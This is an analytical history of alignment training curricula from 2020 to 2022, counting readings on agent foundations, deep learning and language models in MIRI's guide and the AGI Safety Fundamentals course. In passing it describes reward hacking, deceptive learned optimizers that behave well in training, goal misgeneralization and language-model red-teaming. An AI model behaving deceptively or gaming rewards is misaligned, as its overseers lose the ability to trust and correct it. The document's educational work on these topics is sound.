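# Language models and agent foundations in AI alignment training programs, 2020–2022

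## What the comparison counts, and what newcomers read in 2020

AI alignment is research on how to make artificial intelligence systems act as the people who build and use them intend, including systems that may one day be more capable than any person. In 2020 the field had no widely used introductory course. Over the next two years, university groups and small non-profits set up reading courses, coding bootcamps and mentorship programs for newcomers, and the organizers of each had to decide how much room to give to agent foundations and how much to prosaic alignment. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what an ideal reasoner and decision-maker is. It is based mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Prosaic alignment, a term from the researcher Paul Christiano, is work on aligning AI systems built with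 roughly today's machine-learning methods, which in practice means deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data.

Large language models are one kind of deep-learning system. They learn to predict text, and developers can then adapt them to many tasks. The best-known example from the period is GPT-3, which OpenAI released in mid-2020. That year, a good deal of prosaic alignment research concerned video games, simulated robots and image classifiers, so a course that moved away from agent foundations did not necessarily move towards language models. The comparison therefore needs to count whether a program centred deep learning separately from whether it centred language models.

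### Agent foundations

Most formal theories of rational action place the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the difficulties that arise when the agent is part of that world. Demski and Garrabrant, who both worked at MIRI, had begun publishing the material as a series of illustrated posts in October 2018.

*Embedded Agency* compares two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He acts only through the controller, observes only through the screen, and is clever enough to model the whole game in his head. For him the game is a function f from actions to rewards, and he needs to find the action a that maximizes f(a). He never has to think about his own brain, since it is not in the game. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, formalizes this picture. An AIXI agent starts with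 a probability distribution over all computable environments and chooses actions with high expected reward under that distribution. Under some assumptions it does reasonably well in every computable environment. But AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it.

Emmy, the other character, is playing real life, and she is inside the thing she is trying to influence. Demski and Garrabrant divide her difficulties into four overlapping research problems:

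- Decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational, has to explain what "the best action" means when the agent's choice is itself a fact about the environment.
- Embedded world-models are models of a world that is too large to fit inside the reasoner's head. Standard Bayesian reasoning starts from a list of hypotheses that includes the true one, and Emmy cannot store even one complete hypothesis.
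- Robust delegation concerns an agent that builds a smarter successor, or improves itself, and wants the result to keep its goals.
- Subsystem alignment concerns parts of an agent that begin to pursue ends of their own.

The survey is informal. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) later set out to state precisely how AIXI allegedly fails as an embedded agent and to prove that these failures occur.

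A prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a program shows why decision theory is harder for agents of this kind. Each copy must cooperate or defect without hearing from the other. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a copy that defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. The usual argument for defecting takes the other copy's move as given. Defecting is then always better, because it gets 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But the copies run the same deterministic program and have had the same experiences, so they will make the same move. One copy therefore cannot get 3 while the other gets 0, and both do better by cooperating than by defecting.

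The disagreement is about what the program should hold fixed when it considers acting otherwise. Causal decision theory, a standard view in philosophy, holds the other copy's move fixed because the first copy can't cause it to change, and so recommends defection. The rival view treats the decision as the output of one computation running in two places, so the program should choose as though it controlled both copies. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant treat the answer as depending on where the agent draws the boundary around itself, and they leave the question open. The case is more realistic for software than for people, since anyone can copy a program exactly.

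The difficulty also arises without a second copy. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill, and that decides by searching for proofs about what each action leads to. If the agent found a proof of the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0", it would take the five. The sentence would then be true, because ordinary logic treats any conditional with a false first half as true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this sentence is provable, then it is true" can also prove the sentence. So the proof exists, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the smaller bill. Like this example, most of the agent foundations work that newcomers met in 2020 applied logic and probability theory to small idealized cases, without experiments.

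### Prosaic alignment

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it, but for many tasks nobody can write the reward down. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) derives the reward from people's judgements instead. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict rewards that fit these choices, and the agent then trains on the predictions. In the usual formulation, if the reward model gives the two clips total rewards of a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is e^a / (e^a + e^b). Equal rewards give a chance of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Christiano and colleagues solved Atari games and simulated robot locomotion tasks with feedback on less than 1% of the agent's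 interactions, and about an hour of human time was enough to train some new behaviours. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added expert demonstrations, and the combination beat imitation of the experts alone in seven of nine Atari games. They also ran into reward hacking, in which the agent earns high predicted reward through behaviour that people did not want.

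RLHF depends on people judging a model's outputs, but they may be unable to judge a long mathematical proof or a large codebase. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, in the hope that judging an argument is easier than answering the question unaided. Task decomposition breaks a hard question into smaller ones whose answers people can assess, then combines those answers.

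Interpretability research tries to work out what the internal parts of a trained neural network compute. A network may behave well in training for reasons that will not hold later, and someone who could read its internals might notice this. Around 2020 the best-known work of this kind studied image classifiers. "Zoom In" (2020), by Chris Olah and colleagues, traced how the connections in a network build complex detectors from simpler ones. For example, a unit that responds to cars draws on earlier units that respond to windows, wheels and car bodies. The article called such a group of connected units a circuit. This kind of interpretability is deep learning research, but in 2020 it had little to do with text.

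### The counting rule

For reading courses, the comparison counts core readings, which are the texts a course expected every participant to read. The main count excludes optional or "further" readings. Each core reading has one of five labels. The examples below all come from the required readings in the *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, an eight-week adaptation of an early syllabus from Cambridge, England.

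- Classical arguments: the case for AI risk from before deep learning dominated the field. Its main parts are instrumental convergence (agents with very different final goals would still seek resources and resist interference) and the intelligence explosion (AI systems that improve AI systems could advance very quickly). Nick Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" is an example.
- Conceptual arguments about trained networks: reasoning about the goals or strategies that training might produce, usually without experiments. The introduction to "Risks from Learned Optimisation" belongs here. It asks what happens if a trained network is itself searching for ways to reach some objective, and that objective differs from the one its developers trained it on.
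- Training methods: RLHF, scalable oversight and related ways of teaching a system from people. OpenAI's post on debate belongs here.
- Interpretability: for example, a post that sets out Chris Olah's views on safety.
- Agent foundations: for example, "Embedded Agents", the first post of the *Embedded Agency* series.

The comparison counts readings on machine-learning basics, forecasting, governance and careers separately. Otherwise, a course that added a week on government policy would seem to have cut its technical material even if it had kept every technical reading. A text that covers two subjects gets the label of the one that takes up more of the assigned passage.

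Every core reading also gets a yes or a no for whether the system it studies is a language model. A passing mention of GPT-3 is not enough for a yes. This second mark distinguishes readings that fall in the same category, such as two texts on RLHF that both count under training methods. Christiano and colleagues trained agents for Atari games and simulated robots, so their paper gets a no. OpenAI's InstructGPT post of January 2022 gets a yes because it describes RLHF on GPT-3. People ranked the model's answers to written prompts, a reward model learned from the rankings, and reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model. If a course replaced the older text with the newer one, its balance between theory and machine learning would stay the same, but its count of readings about language models would rise by one.

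The line between labels is not always clear. Demski and Garrabrant's subsystem alignment is closely related to the learned optimizers of "Risks from Learned Optimisation", and it counts as agent foundations only because it concerns agents in general, while learned optimizers are products of machine learning. The references on MIRI's *Embedded Agency* page also fall on both sides. They include Demski's own technical notes, a paper on reinforcement learning with a corrupted reward signal, and one by Christiano and two co-authors on supervising strong learners with the help of weaker experts. A shift of one or two readings between neighbouring labels is therefore weak evidence compared with the complete disappearance of a label from a syllabus.

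Counts of this kind also give every reading equal weight, though the readings vary widely in length. In the *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, one required item is a pair of lectures, another is a blog post, and a third is the introduction and three of the eleven proposals in a long overview. The number of titles is therefore only a rough guide to the time participants spent. It is an even weaker guide to the discussion sessions, where a facilitator with a strong interest in decision theory could spend an hour on one short post. A syllabus also does not show what participants skipped. In the summer 2021 round of the Cambridge course, many participants did not do the written exercises or found little use in them because the facilitators did not ask about them, and participants may have treated some of the readings the same way.

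Bootcamps and mentorship programs need other measures. A bootcamp may assign almost no reading and fill its days with programming, so it makes sense to count the hours or days scheduled for each subject. In a mentorship program, the nearest equivalent is the stream, a group of participants who work on one mentor's research agenda. Streams differ in size, and mentors change their agendas, so a list of five mentors does not mean that a fifth of the participants worked on each subject. Shares of readings, hours and mentors are not directly comparable. A program with one agent foundations mentor in ten did not necessarily teach twice as much of the subject as a course with one such reading in twenty. It is safer to compare one program over time, or programs that used the same format.

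### Where a newcomer could start in 2020

People who later ran the Cambridge course remember that the standard advice to newcomers in 2020 was to read everything on the AI Alignment Forum and talk to researchers. The Forum is a website for technical discussion run by the team behind LessWrong, an older discussion site about rationality and AI. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) lists easier entry for new people as one of the core design goals. The Forum also took over the contents of the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, which MIRI had run for two years, so it launched with a stock of MIRI-style theory.

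The Forum carried machine-learning research as well as theory from the start. Before the launch, its team asked 34 early users how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of everything they saw). According to the Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, theoretical research typical of MIRI or of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley averaged 4.4, and machine-learning research typical of the safety teams at OpenAI or DeepMind averaged 4.2. The sample was small, and these were invited users, most of them presumably researchers already. Still, the two averages are close, and a newcomer who followed the instruction to read everything would have read a lot of both kinds of work.

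For readers who could not read everything, the Forum recommended sequences, which are series of posts in a fixed order. Three appeared with the launch in 2018. The first was *Embedded Agency*. The second, *Iterated Amplification*, by Christiano, then at OpenAI, describes a form of scalable oversight. A person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of an AI system, a new system learns to imitate the person and the copies together, and the cycle repeats with the stronger system. The third was *Value Learning*, by Rohin Shah, then at the Berkeley centre. It discusses whether a machine could infer people's preferences from their behaviour, then re-examines the classical argument that an advanced AI would behave as though it were maximizing a single utility function, a numerical score for outcomes.

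The version of *Welcome & FAQ!* that the Forum's team published in 2021, shortly before the site's third birthday, lists a fourth recommendation, Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do.) Ngo's sequence rebuilds the case for AI risk with machine learning as its starting point. It came out in September 2020, too late for most of that year's newcomers to start with it, and the date on which the Forum's team added it to the list is uncertain. It is therefore safer to describe the 2020 list as the three launch sequences, with Ngo's as a possible fourth in the last months. The site's current pages don't show what it recommended in 2020. In June 2026 the AI Alignment Forum's *The Library* still had all four, but alongside sequences on interpretability and on reasoning in language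 models that did not exist in 2020.

Under the five labels, *Embedded Agency* is agent foundations, *Iterated Amplification* is training methods, and Ngo's sequence is conceptual argument about trained networks. *Value Learning* is the hardest of the four to classify. Some of its posts cover inverse reinforcement learning, a machine-learning technique that infers a reward function from observed behaviour, and others criticise the classical arguments. The closest label is conceptual argument. If *Value Learning* is classified that way, agent foundations made up a third of the list at the launch and a quarter after Ngo's sequence was added. No sequence was about interpretability or language models.

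The order of the list may have mattered more than its proportions. One reader, commenting on *Welcome & FAQ!*, recalled coming to the field in late 2021 and following the recommendations literally. This person tried to read the illustrated *Embedded Agency* before any other alignment research because it was at the top of the list, and found it a confusing introduction, but later came to appreciate it. For some time, the reader didn't know of anything important beyond the four texts. Another commenter complained that the list had nothing on interpretability and that Christiano's work had moved well past amplification. These are two people's impressions from after 2020, but the three older sequences they describe were the same in 2020.

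MIRI offered a much longer course of self-study. Soares, in *A Guide to MIRI’s Research*, lists textbooks and papers for people who want to do MIRI's kind of research, and describes that research as looking "much more like pure mathematics than software engineering or practical machine learning". MIRI added dated notes to the guide over the years, and the notes fix which version was live. A reader in 2020 saw the note of March 2019 at the top. The note of June 2022, which reports that MIRI was hiring less and sends people with further questions to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that works on machine learning, did not yet exist. The body of the guide had changed little since 2015. It has 18 subject headings for background study:

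| Part of the guide | Subjects |
|---|---|
| The basics | set theory; computability and logic; probability theory; probabilistic inference; statistics; machine learning; artificial intelligence |
| Within the research topics | decision theory; game theory; provability logic; first-order logic |
| Other tools | discrete mathematics; linear algebra; type theory; category theory; topology; computability and complexity; program verification |

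One of the guide's 18 headings is machine learning, for which Soares recommends Andrew Ng's online course and a theoretical textbook. Adding the closely related headings of statistics and artificial intelligence raises the share to only a sixth. Statistics is included because of a second MIRI agenda, on advanced machine-learning systems, which the guide itself does not cover. The few additions after 2015 leaned toward machine learning: a statistics textbook, a machine-learning textbook and the paper that set out the second agenda.

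After the basics, a reader was to choose one of six research topics: realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection (how to trust a reasoner smarter than oneself), corrigibility (how to build an agent that accepts correction) and value learning. All six belong to agent foundations. Soares introduces most of them with a small puzzle. For logical uncertainty, he describes a black box containing a complicated machine that sends a ball out of one of two chutes. A reasoner may know exactly how the machine works and still lack the time to deduce which chute. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this state, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every consequence of what it knows. For world-models, he supposes that people value only diamonds and asks how much diamond there is in a universe simulated by a given Turing machine. Only the value-learning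 topic is close to the concerns of prosaic alignment. Its opening example is a system trained on pictures of happy and sad people, which infers that people want small smiling figures and starts making them.

Soares explains this emphasis by saying he would rather have a theory of general intelligence before building systems that might become superintelligent. He grants that practical systems can come before the theory that explains them, and that researchers may learn from building them, but he considers that order imprudent in this case. A beginner has to accept this argument before several years of mathematics make sense as preparation for work on AI, and Soares notes that he does not try to justify the choice of topics in the guide. He also tells readers not to grind through the books for their own sake.

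By 2020 the guide was no longer MIRI's first recommendation, even for its own field. In the note of March 2019, MIRI advised people with a background in computer science or software engineering to apply for workshops on AI risk and for engineering jobs at MIRI, and added that they needed no prior familiarity with its research. It told anyone who wanted to understand the research to begin with *Embedded Agency* and a general guide to starting in the field, and to use the older reading list for references. For those who wanted exercises, MIRI suggested a set by Garrabrant on fixed-point theorems, which guarantee that a function returns some input unchanged. His advice on which mathematics to learn was "to learn enough math to understand all fixed point theorems." The Forum and MIRI thus both sent newcomers first to *Embedded Agency*, a text on agent foundations. The Forum followed it with a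 sequence about training methods, and MIRI with more mathematics.

The second piece of advice was to talk to researchers, so there is no list to count. What newcomers learned that way depended on whom they knew, and it favoured people confident enough to ask an expert basic questions. Researchers also spent time explaining the same ideas repeatedly. Some people already in the field saw no great problem in this. They had found their own way through the source material and suspected that anyone serious could do the same. People who managed it plausibly tended to become good researchers, but that does not mean the route was efficient, even for them.

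Local reading groups might have filled the gap, and one at Cambridge tried to. Its members read a paper or a blog post and met to discuss it. Newcomers could not follow the discussion and did not return, while experienced members kept explaining the same basic ideas. It was also unclear whether the group expected people to know machine learning. Late in 2020, one of the local organizers discussed the problem with Ngo, who offered to put together a reading list.

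## The AGI Safety Fundamentals reading list, from early 2021 to late 2022

Ngo's offer followed a conversation in November 2020 about the Cambridge discussion group's need for an onboarding course. He had been a research engineer at DeepMind and was studying for a PhD at Cambridge. He used existing texts because he did not have time to write many new ones, and he thought about what would have helped him most when he was new to the subject. In the podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Filan (2022) introduces him as a researcher on AI governance and forecasting at OpenAI. Ngo decided how much agent foundations to include, and although he had worked at machine-learning laboratories, he put some of MIRI's writing on the list from the start.

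Effective Altruism Cambridge ran the course under the name AGI Safety Fundamentals. The pilot lasted from January to March 2021. Its ten participants led AI safety groups around the world, and the organizers wanted them to facilitate later rounds. Ngo facilitated one group of five, and Evan Hubinger, lead author of "Risks from Learned Optimisation", facilitated the other.

For the second round, the organizers accepted applications online. They expected about 50 and received between 230 and 268, depending on which of their own figures is used. The round ran in July and August 2021 with 168 participants and 28 facilitators. Each week, participants read for roughly two hours and met in groups of about five for an hour and a half. After seven weeks, they could spend four more on a project of their own. About 120 participants, or 71%, attended at least three-quarters of the discussions. A third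 round followed in January 2022, with a separate track for people interested in AI governance.

### Three snapshots of a changing list

Ngo revised the list between rounds and sometimes during a round. Three versions give a fair picture of how it developed, but none is a perfect record of what participants read in any one round.

The earliest version survives in the *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, though whoever adapted it from the Cambridge syllabus seems to have rearranged it. The adaptation has eight weeks, while the pilot had seven. Two of its weeks, both on threat models (accounts of how AI might cause a catastrophe), have the same introduction and exercises, so the adapter probably split one week into two. The adaptation also can't be exactly what the pilot group saw in January 2021, because it links to a podcast episode from 17 February and requires a post that Andrew Critch published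 that year. It may be closer to the summer's list. One summer participant complained that a governance research agenda mostly repeated intuitions and open questions, and the adaptation requires a text that fits this description, which was no longer a core reading by October.

Ngo published the next version in October 2021, for the round beginning in January 2022. He said he would keep updating it until shortly before the start, and he replaced at least one core reading after publication.

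The last version is an archived document that announces a round for February 2023. Its optional readings include papers from the autumn of 2022, including one that traces a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The participants of January 2022 therefore cannot have read this version, and the October version is a better guide to what they read. At least some of the changes between the two versions were gradual. *Summaries alignment fundamentals curriculum* covers texts read from July to early September 2022, and explains that some summaries are missing because the curriculum changed in the meantime.

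| Week | Early 2021 (as adapted) | October 2021 | Late 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AGI and superintelligence: 3 readings | AGI: 4 readings, 80 min | AGI: 5 readings, 75 min |
| 2 | Goals and misalignment: 3 | Goals and misalignment: 4, 115 min | Goals and misalignment: 4, 90 min |
| 3 | Threat models, part 1: 2 | Threat models and types of solutions: 4, 110 min | Threat models and types of solutions: 5, 100 min |
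| 4 | Threat models, part 2: 2 | Learning from humans: 4, 60 min plus one untimed reading | Learning from humans: 6, 70 min plus one full paper |
| 5 | Learning from humans: 3 | Decomposing tasks: 4, 120 min | Decomposing tasks: 5, 110 min |
| 6 | Decomposing tasks: 3 | Other paradigms (interpretability and agent foundations): 4, 115 min | Interpretability: 5, 95 min |
| 7 | Other paradigms (agent foundations, interpretability, open-ended AI): 3 | AI governance: 4, 125 min | Agent foundations, governance and careers: 5, 105–110 min |
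| 8 | Governance: 2 | Projects | Projects |
| Total | 21 readings | 28 readings, 725 min | 35 readings, 645–650 min |

The minutes are Ngo's estimates, and the adapted list doesn't include any. The October list gives no time for the reading on inverse reinforcement learning, because participants chose a text according to what they already knew. The late 2022 list gives no time for the full paper that participants chose in week 4. Both totals are therefore somewhat low. They also leave out week 0, an optional introduction to machine learning. A required choice of one text from several counts as one reading.

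### The balance by subject

Sorted by the labels for core readings, the three versions look like this:

| Subject | Early 2021 | October 2021 | Late 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical arguments | 2 | 3 (75 min) | 3 (55 min) |
| Conceptual arguments about trained networks | 7 | 7 (185 min) | 8 (170 min) |
| Training methods | 6 | 8 (180 min plus one untimed reading) | 11 (180 min plus one full paper) |
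| Interpretability | 1 | 2 (60 min) | 5 (95 min) |
| Agent foundations | 1 | 2 (55 min) | 2 (25–30 min) |
| Machine-learning background and forecasting | 2 | 2 (45 min) | 3 (40 min) |
| Governance and careers | 2 | 4 (125 min) | 3 (80 min) |

Some of these labels are debatable. A catalogue of AI systems that exploited badly specified rewards counts as conceptual argument, though it consists of real examples. So does a talk by Christiano that maps the whole field. Neither choice affects the rows for agent foundations or interpretability.

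Deep learning dominated the technical readings from the start. Excluding the last two rows of the table, 14 of the 17 readings in early 2021 concerned training methods, interpretability or the behaviour of trained networks. The figures were 17 of 22 in October 2021 and 24 of 29 in late 2022, so the share stayed close to four-fifths.

The deep-learning readings became more empirical. Many of the early ones were arguments about what trained systems might do, and didn't examine any. By a rough count, only two core readings in early 2021, the posts on RLHF and debate, described experiments or observed behaviour in actual systems. About seven did in October 2021, and about thirteen in late 2022. A few participants in the summer of 2021 had found the readings "philosophical" or abstract and asked for more on current machine-learning issues, and the later versions moved in that direction.

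Governance lost far more reading time than any technical subject. In October 2021 it had its own week and 125 minutes of reading, more than twice as much as agent foundations. In late 2022 it had 50 minutes, plus 30 for a text on careers. This cut is easy to understand, because people who wanted more governance could take the separate governance track. Agent foundations lost 25 to 30 minutes and had no parallel track.

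Part of the apparent change comes from revised time estimates for texts that stayed on the list. Between October 2021 and late 2022, the listed time for "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, dropped from 15 minutes to 5. Bostrom's chapter on instrumental convergence went from 45 to 25, and the opening post of *Embedded Agency* from 25 to 15. Three other estimates changed by five minutes each. The six works were the same, though Ngo may have assigned slightly different passages. With October's estimates, the later list would total about 690 minutes instead of 645.

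Participants also spent more time than the planned minutes suggest. The 83 who returned the feedback form after the summer round reported an average of 4.8 hours a week. That left more than three hours outside the discussion, compared with two hours of planned reading. They may have spent some of the extra time on exercises and optional texts.

### The classical arguments and the question of goals

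The time for classical arguments appears to fall by 20 minutes after October 2021, entirely because of a new estimate for Bostrom's chapter. Both versions include the same three texts: Nate Soares's "Four Background Claims", a short statement of why MIRI worried about AI; an extract by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon on the intelligence explosion; and Bostrom's chapter, which argues for instrumental convergence. Only Bostrom's argument was also on the early list, as a paper. Participants in late 2022 still encountered it in week 2, before any technique for training a system.

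The material around Bostrom's text had changed more. Bostrom reasons about agents that have final goals, whatever those are. A course built around machine learning also has to explain why a trained network would have goals at all, and one former participant thought Ngo had left a gap there.

The early list required Rohin Shah's post "Will Humans Build Goal-Directed Agents?", and the October list made it optional. A commenter who had taken the course earlier in 2021 had not found the post very convincing and did not mind the change, but pointed out that the remaining core readings for week 2 all assumed that AGI would have large-scale goals. The commenter had assumed the same before the course, reasoning that every AI system trains on an objective function, so a superintelligence would presumably try to optimize the world for that function. Ngo's own essay on goals and agency had shown that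 this conclusion does not follow.

The inference from training to behaviour has a gap. In the late 2022 notes, Ngo explains that a reward function changes a policy (the rule by which a system chooses its actions) during training, but the policy does not use the function while playing StarCraft. Something that merely correlated with reward, such as gathering resources, may drive its moves. The policy may also have no unified goal, which was the possibility the commenter wanted participants to consider.

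Ngo replied that this was a great point and that he should change the last reading of the week, but he had trouble finding a text he was happy with. He first thought of using his own sequence, then chose two sections of Joe Carlsmith's report "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?", which discuss what goal-directedness means and why people might build systems that have it. By late 2022 he had made Carlsmith's report optional too, and the last core reading of the week was his own paper "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" (2022), on how misaligned goals might arise in trained networks.

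The exchange also has some bearing on agent foundations, because a theory of ideal agents applies most directly to systems that pursue goals coherently. Participants who doubt that trained networks will do this have less reason to study the theory. Those who accept the classical picture without question may not see why others have this doubt.

Ngo made a related change to the material on learned optimization. In October 2021 participants spent 75 minutes on the introduction to "Risks from Learned Optimisation" and its part on deception, the possibility that a network with its own objective might behave well in training so that its developers leave that objective alone. Summer participants had often reported still being confused about learned optimizers. In late 2022 both parts were optional, and two easier texts covered similar material in 40 minutes. One is a blog post in which the machine-learning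 researcher Jacob Steinhardt makes the argument about deception. The other, by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, reports experiments in simple video games. In one game the agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which always lay at the far end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent tended to run past it to the end, so it had learned a goal that matched the reward only in the training levels.

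### Language models in the core readings

In early 2021 no core reading had a language model as its main subject. Participants learned about RLHF from the post on Atari games and simulated robots. The October version had two readings on language models, both from OpenAI, which Ngo listed at 25 and 45 minutes respectively. "Learning to Summarise with Human Feedback" (2020) applied RLHF to a model that summarizes online posts. In "Recursively Summarising Books with Human Feedback" (2021), a model summarizes short passages, then summarizes the summaries, until one short text covers the whole book. People can judge each summary against the shorter texts it came from, without reading the book, so the work tests task decomposition as well as language models.

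Five core readings in late 2022 qualify:

- The InstructGPT post, on RLHF with GPT-3, took 10 minutes.
- A 10-minute post described a model that writes critiques of summaries. Human evaluators noticed more flaws when they could read its critiques.
- A third text, also 10 minutes, was on red-teaming, the deliberate search for failures. The researchers used one language model to write questions that would draw harmful answers from another.
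- The work on summarizing books stayed, but as a 5-minute blog post instead of a long extract from the paper.
- A post on editing facts in GPT, again 10 minutes, belonged to the week on interpretability. The researchers located where a model stored an association, such as the city where a landmark stands, and changed the network's weights so that it gave a different answer.

The number of readings on language models rose from two to five, but their total listed time fell from 70 minutes to 45, mostly because of the shift to blog posts. Their share of the core titles rose from 7% to 14%, while their share of the listed time fell from nearly 10% to 7%.

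Neither measure is quite right, because participants chose which full paper to read in week 4. They read blog posts on four projects (the RLHF work on Atari and robots, InstructGPT, critiques, and red-teaming) and then the complete paper on the one that interested them most. Ngo told anyone who could not decide to read the critiques paper. All the options except the Atari paper concern language models. Ngo gave no reading times for the full papers, but the course asked for about two hours of preparation a week, including the exercise, and the other week 4 readings took 70 minutes. That left at most 50 minutes for the paper. A participant who kept to the plan and chose a language model paper could therefore have spent up to 95 minutes on language models, or about 14% of the total, compared with 45 minutes for one who chose the Atari paper.

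The share of the core reading about language models rose from zero to at most about a seventh by the end of 2022, so they did not take over the course. Most of week 5 consisted of texts on debate and amplification, which dated largely from 2018 and 2019 and described methods for training many kinds of AI systems. Ngo describes debate as a way to evaluate claims by language models, but the experiments in the assigned part of the debate paper used images.

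Language models were more prominent in the optional material. By late 2022 about half of the twelve further readings for week 4 used them, and week 0 included a demonstration of Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code. One exercise had participants ask an OpenAI model how it would achieve a large-scale goal, then how it would carry out each step, until the answers stopped making sense. For the final project, Ngo suggested looking for new properties of GPT-3, or for cases in which a model can do what the user wants but does something else. Beginners could do these projects by typing prompts, without training a network, so language models were convenient for a short course even where the core texts concerned other systems.

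Readings from a research tradition at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI stopped being required in the same week of the course. The early list required a summary of assistance games, the centre's proposal that a machine should be uncertain about what people want and learn it from them while helping. In October 2021 the required reading was on inverse reinforcement learning. By late 2022 both were optional, and the core instead included a short post in which Christiano argues that inferring what people want would remain hard. A person who plays a losing chess move may have wanted to lose or may have made a mistake, and a machine needs a model of how people go wrong to tell which. Ngo writes in his notes that the theoretical case for using these methods on tasks people can't evaluate depends on implausibly accurate models of human irrationality. The core thus dropped a prosaic approach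 entirely but kept two readings on agent foundations.

### Interpretability moves out of "other paradigms"

The early and October versions put interpretability and agent foundations in the same week, under the heading of other paradigms for safety work. The week's introduction presented both as attempts to change how people do AI research. The early list had one required reading on each, plus a paper on open-ended AI, meaning systems that keep producing new behaviours without a fixed end point. The interpretability reading summarized Chris Olah's opinions, and his "Zoom In" was optional. The October list made "Zoom In" a core reading, dropped the paper on open-ended AI, and added a second text on agent foundations. This gave the two subjects almost equal time, with 60 minutes for interpretability and 55 for agent foundations.

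In 2021 Ngo had presented interpretability and agent foundations as two comparable bets on a different kind of research. By late 2022 the heading "other paradigms" was gone. Interpretability was now a main technical subject and had week 6 to itself, with 95 minutes and five readings. Agent foundations shared week 7, the last week of reading, with two nontechnical topics, governance and careers.

Little of this growth came from readings on language models. "Zoom In" (35 minutes) and an older article on feature visualization (20 minutes) both study image classifiers. Feature visualization starts with random noise and adjusts the image step by step until it strongly activates a chosen part of the network, which gives a rough idea of what that part responds to. Another 20 minutes went to a study of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, which tested whether human chess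 concepts could be read from the network's internal activity and when in training they appeared. A 10-minute note by Olah compares interpretability with reverse-engineering a computer program. Only the remaining 10 minutes, on editing facts in GPT, concerned a language model.

The core readings on interpretability were mainly about vision, but the further readings gave more weight to language models. They included work on a mathematical framework for transformers (the kind of network behind most advanced language models), a circuit in GPT-2 Small, and a method for finding what a language model internally represents as true.

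### Agent foundations, from its peak to the last week

The opening post of *Embedded Agency* was the only agent foundations reading among the 21 required readings in early 2021. The topic's share peaked in October 2021 at two readings out of 28, between 7% and 8% of the core by both number of readings and minutes. By late 2022 its share had fallen to two readings out of 35, which took 25 to 30 minutes, or about 4% of the listed time.

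The decline is also somewhat smaller than it looks, because the listed time for the *Embedded Agency* post had dropped by ten minutes. With October's estimates throughout, agent foundations would have 35 to 40 minutes in late 2022, or between 5% and 6% of the total. The added full paper would lower that share again, to around 5% for a participant who spent the longest time the plan allowed on it.

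Some participants read less than this. In the summer of 2021 the organizers replaced the last three weeks of reading for groups interested in governance, and the weeks they dropped probably included the reading on agent foundations. A few groups also lost all their members during that round. In late 2022 agent foundations was in the last week of reading, when a group that had lost members would have had the fewest people left to discuss it.

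The content changed along with the time. In October 2021 the companion to *Embedded Agency* was "MIRI's Approach", a 30-minute essay in which Soares defends the search for new mathematical frameworks for thinking about intelligence. Late 2022 participants could find it only among the further readings. The core now asked them to choose one of three short pieces:

- Logical induction, by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, addresses logical uncertainty, one of the research topics in MIRI's older study guide. The method gives probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market, and sets them so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profit while risking only a limited loss.
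- Finite factored sets, also by Garrabrant, is a framework intended to supersede Judea Pearl's standard account of causation. Pearl's method starts with variables that someone has already chosen. Garrabrant's starts with the set of possible worlds and asks in which ways it splits into independent factors.
- Causal influence diagrams, by Tom Everitt and colleagues, formalize the incentives of agents trained by reinforcement learning. An arrow from one part of the diagram to another shows an influence, and the pattern of arrows can show whether an agent would benefit from changing something its designers wanted it to leave alone.

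This replacement had some merit. In 2021 the core readings explained why MIRI wanted a theory and which problems were open, but included no finished results. A year later each participant saw at least one piece of research, though they no longer had to read the case for doing it. The third option is also closer to machine learning than the others, so a participant could complete the week with 15 minutes on MIRI's program and 15 on the incentives of reinforcement learners.

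In a note for the week, Ngo warns that agent foundations has less connection to existing systems than the earlier approaches, and that "there are many disagreements about how relevant it is for deep-learning-based systems". The note is accurate. The introduction to week 5 includes a similar warning that amplification and debate are less well tested than ordinary training methods, along with an argument that they are more likely to work on much more capable systems. For agent foundations, that kind of positive argument was in Soares's essay, which was no longer core reading.

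Ngo's discussion prompts also let participants make the case for agent foundations. In week 7, he asked them to name cases in which scientists found a mathematical formalism that made sense of something they had been confused about, and to say how much hope these cases should give to agent foundations. He added that the easiest examples come from physics. In week 3, he asked whether it was reasonable for most of the readings to assume the current paradigm of deep learning, given that AI might move to a different one. If it did, a general theory of agents might keep more of its value than work specific to neural networks.

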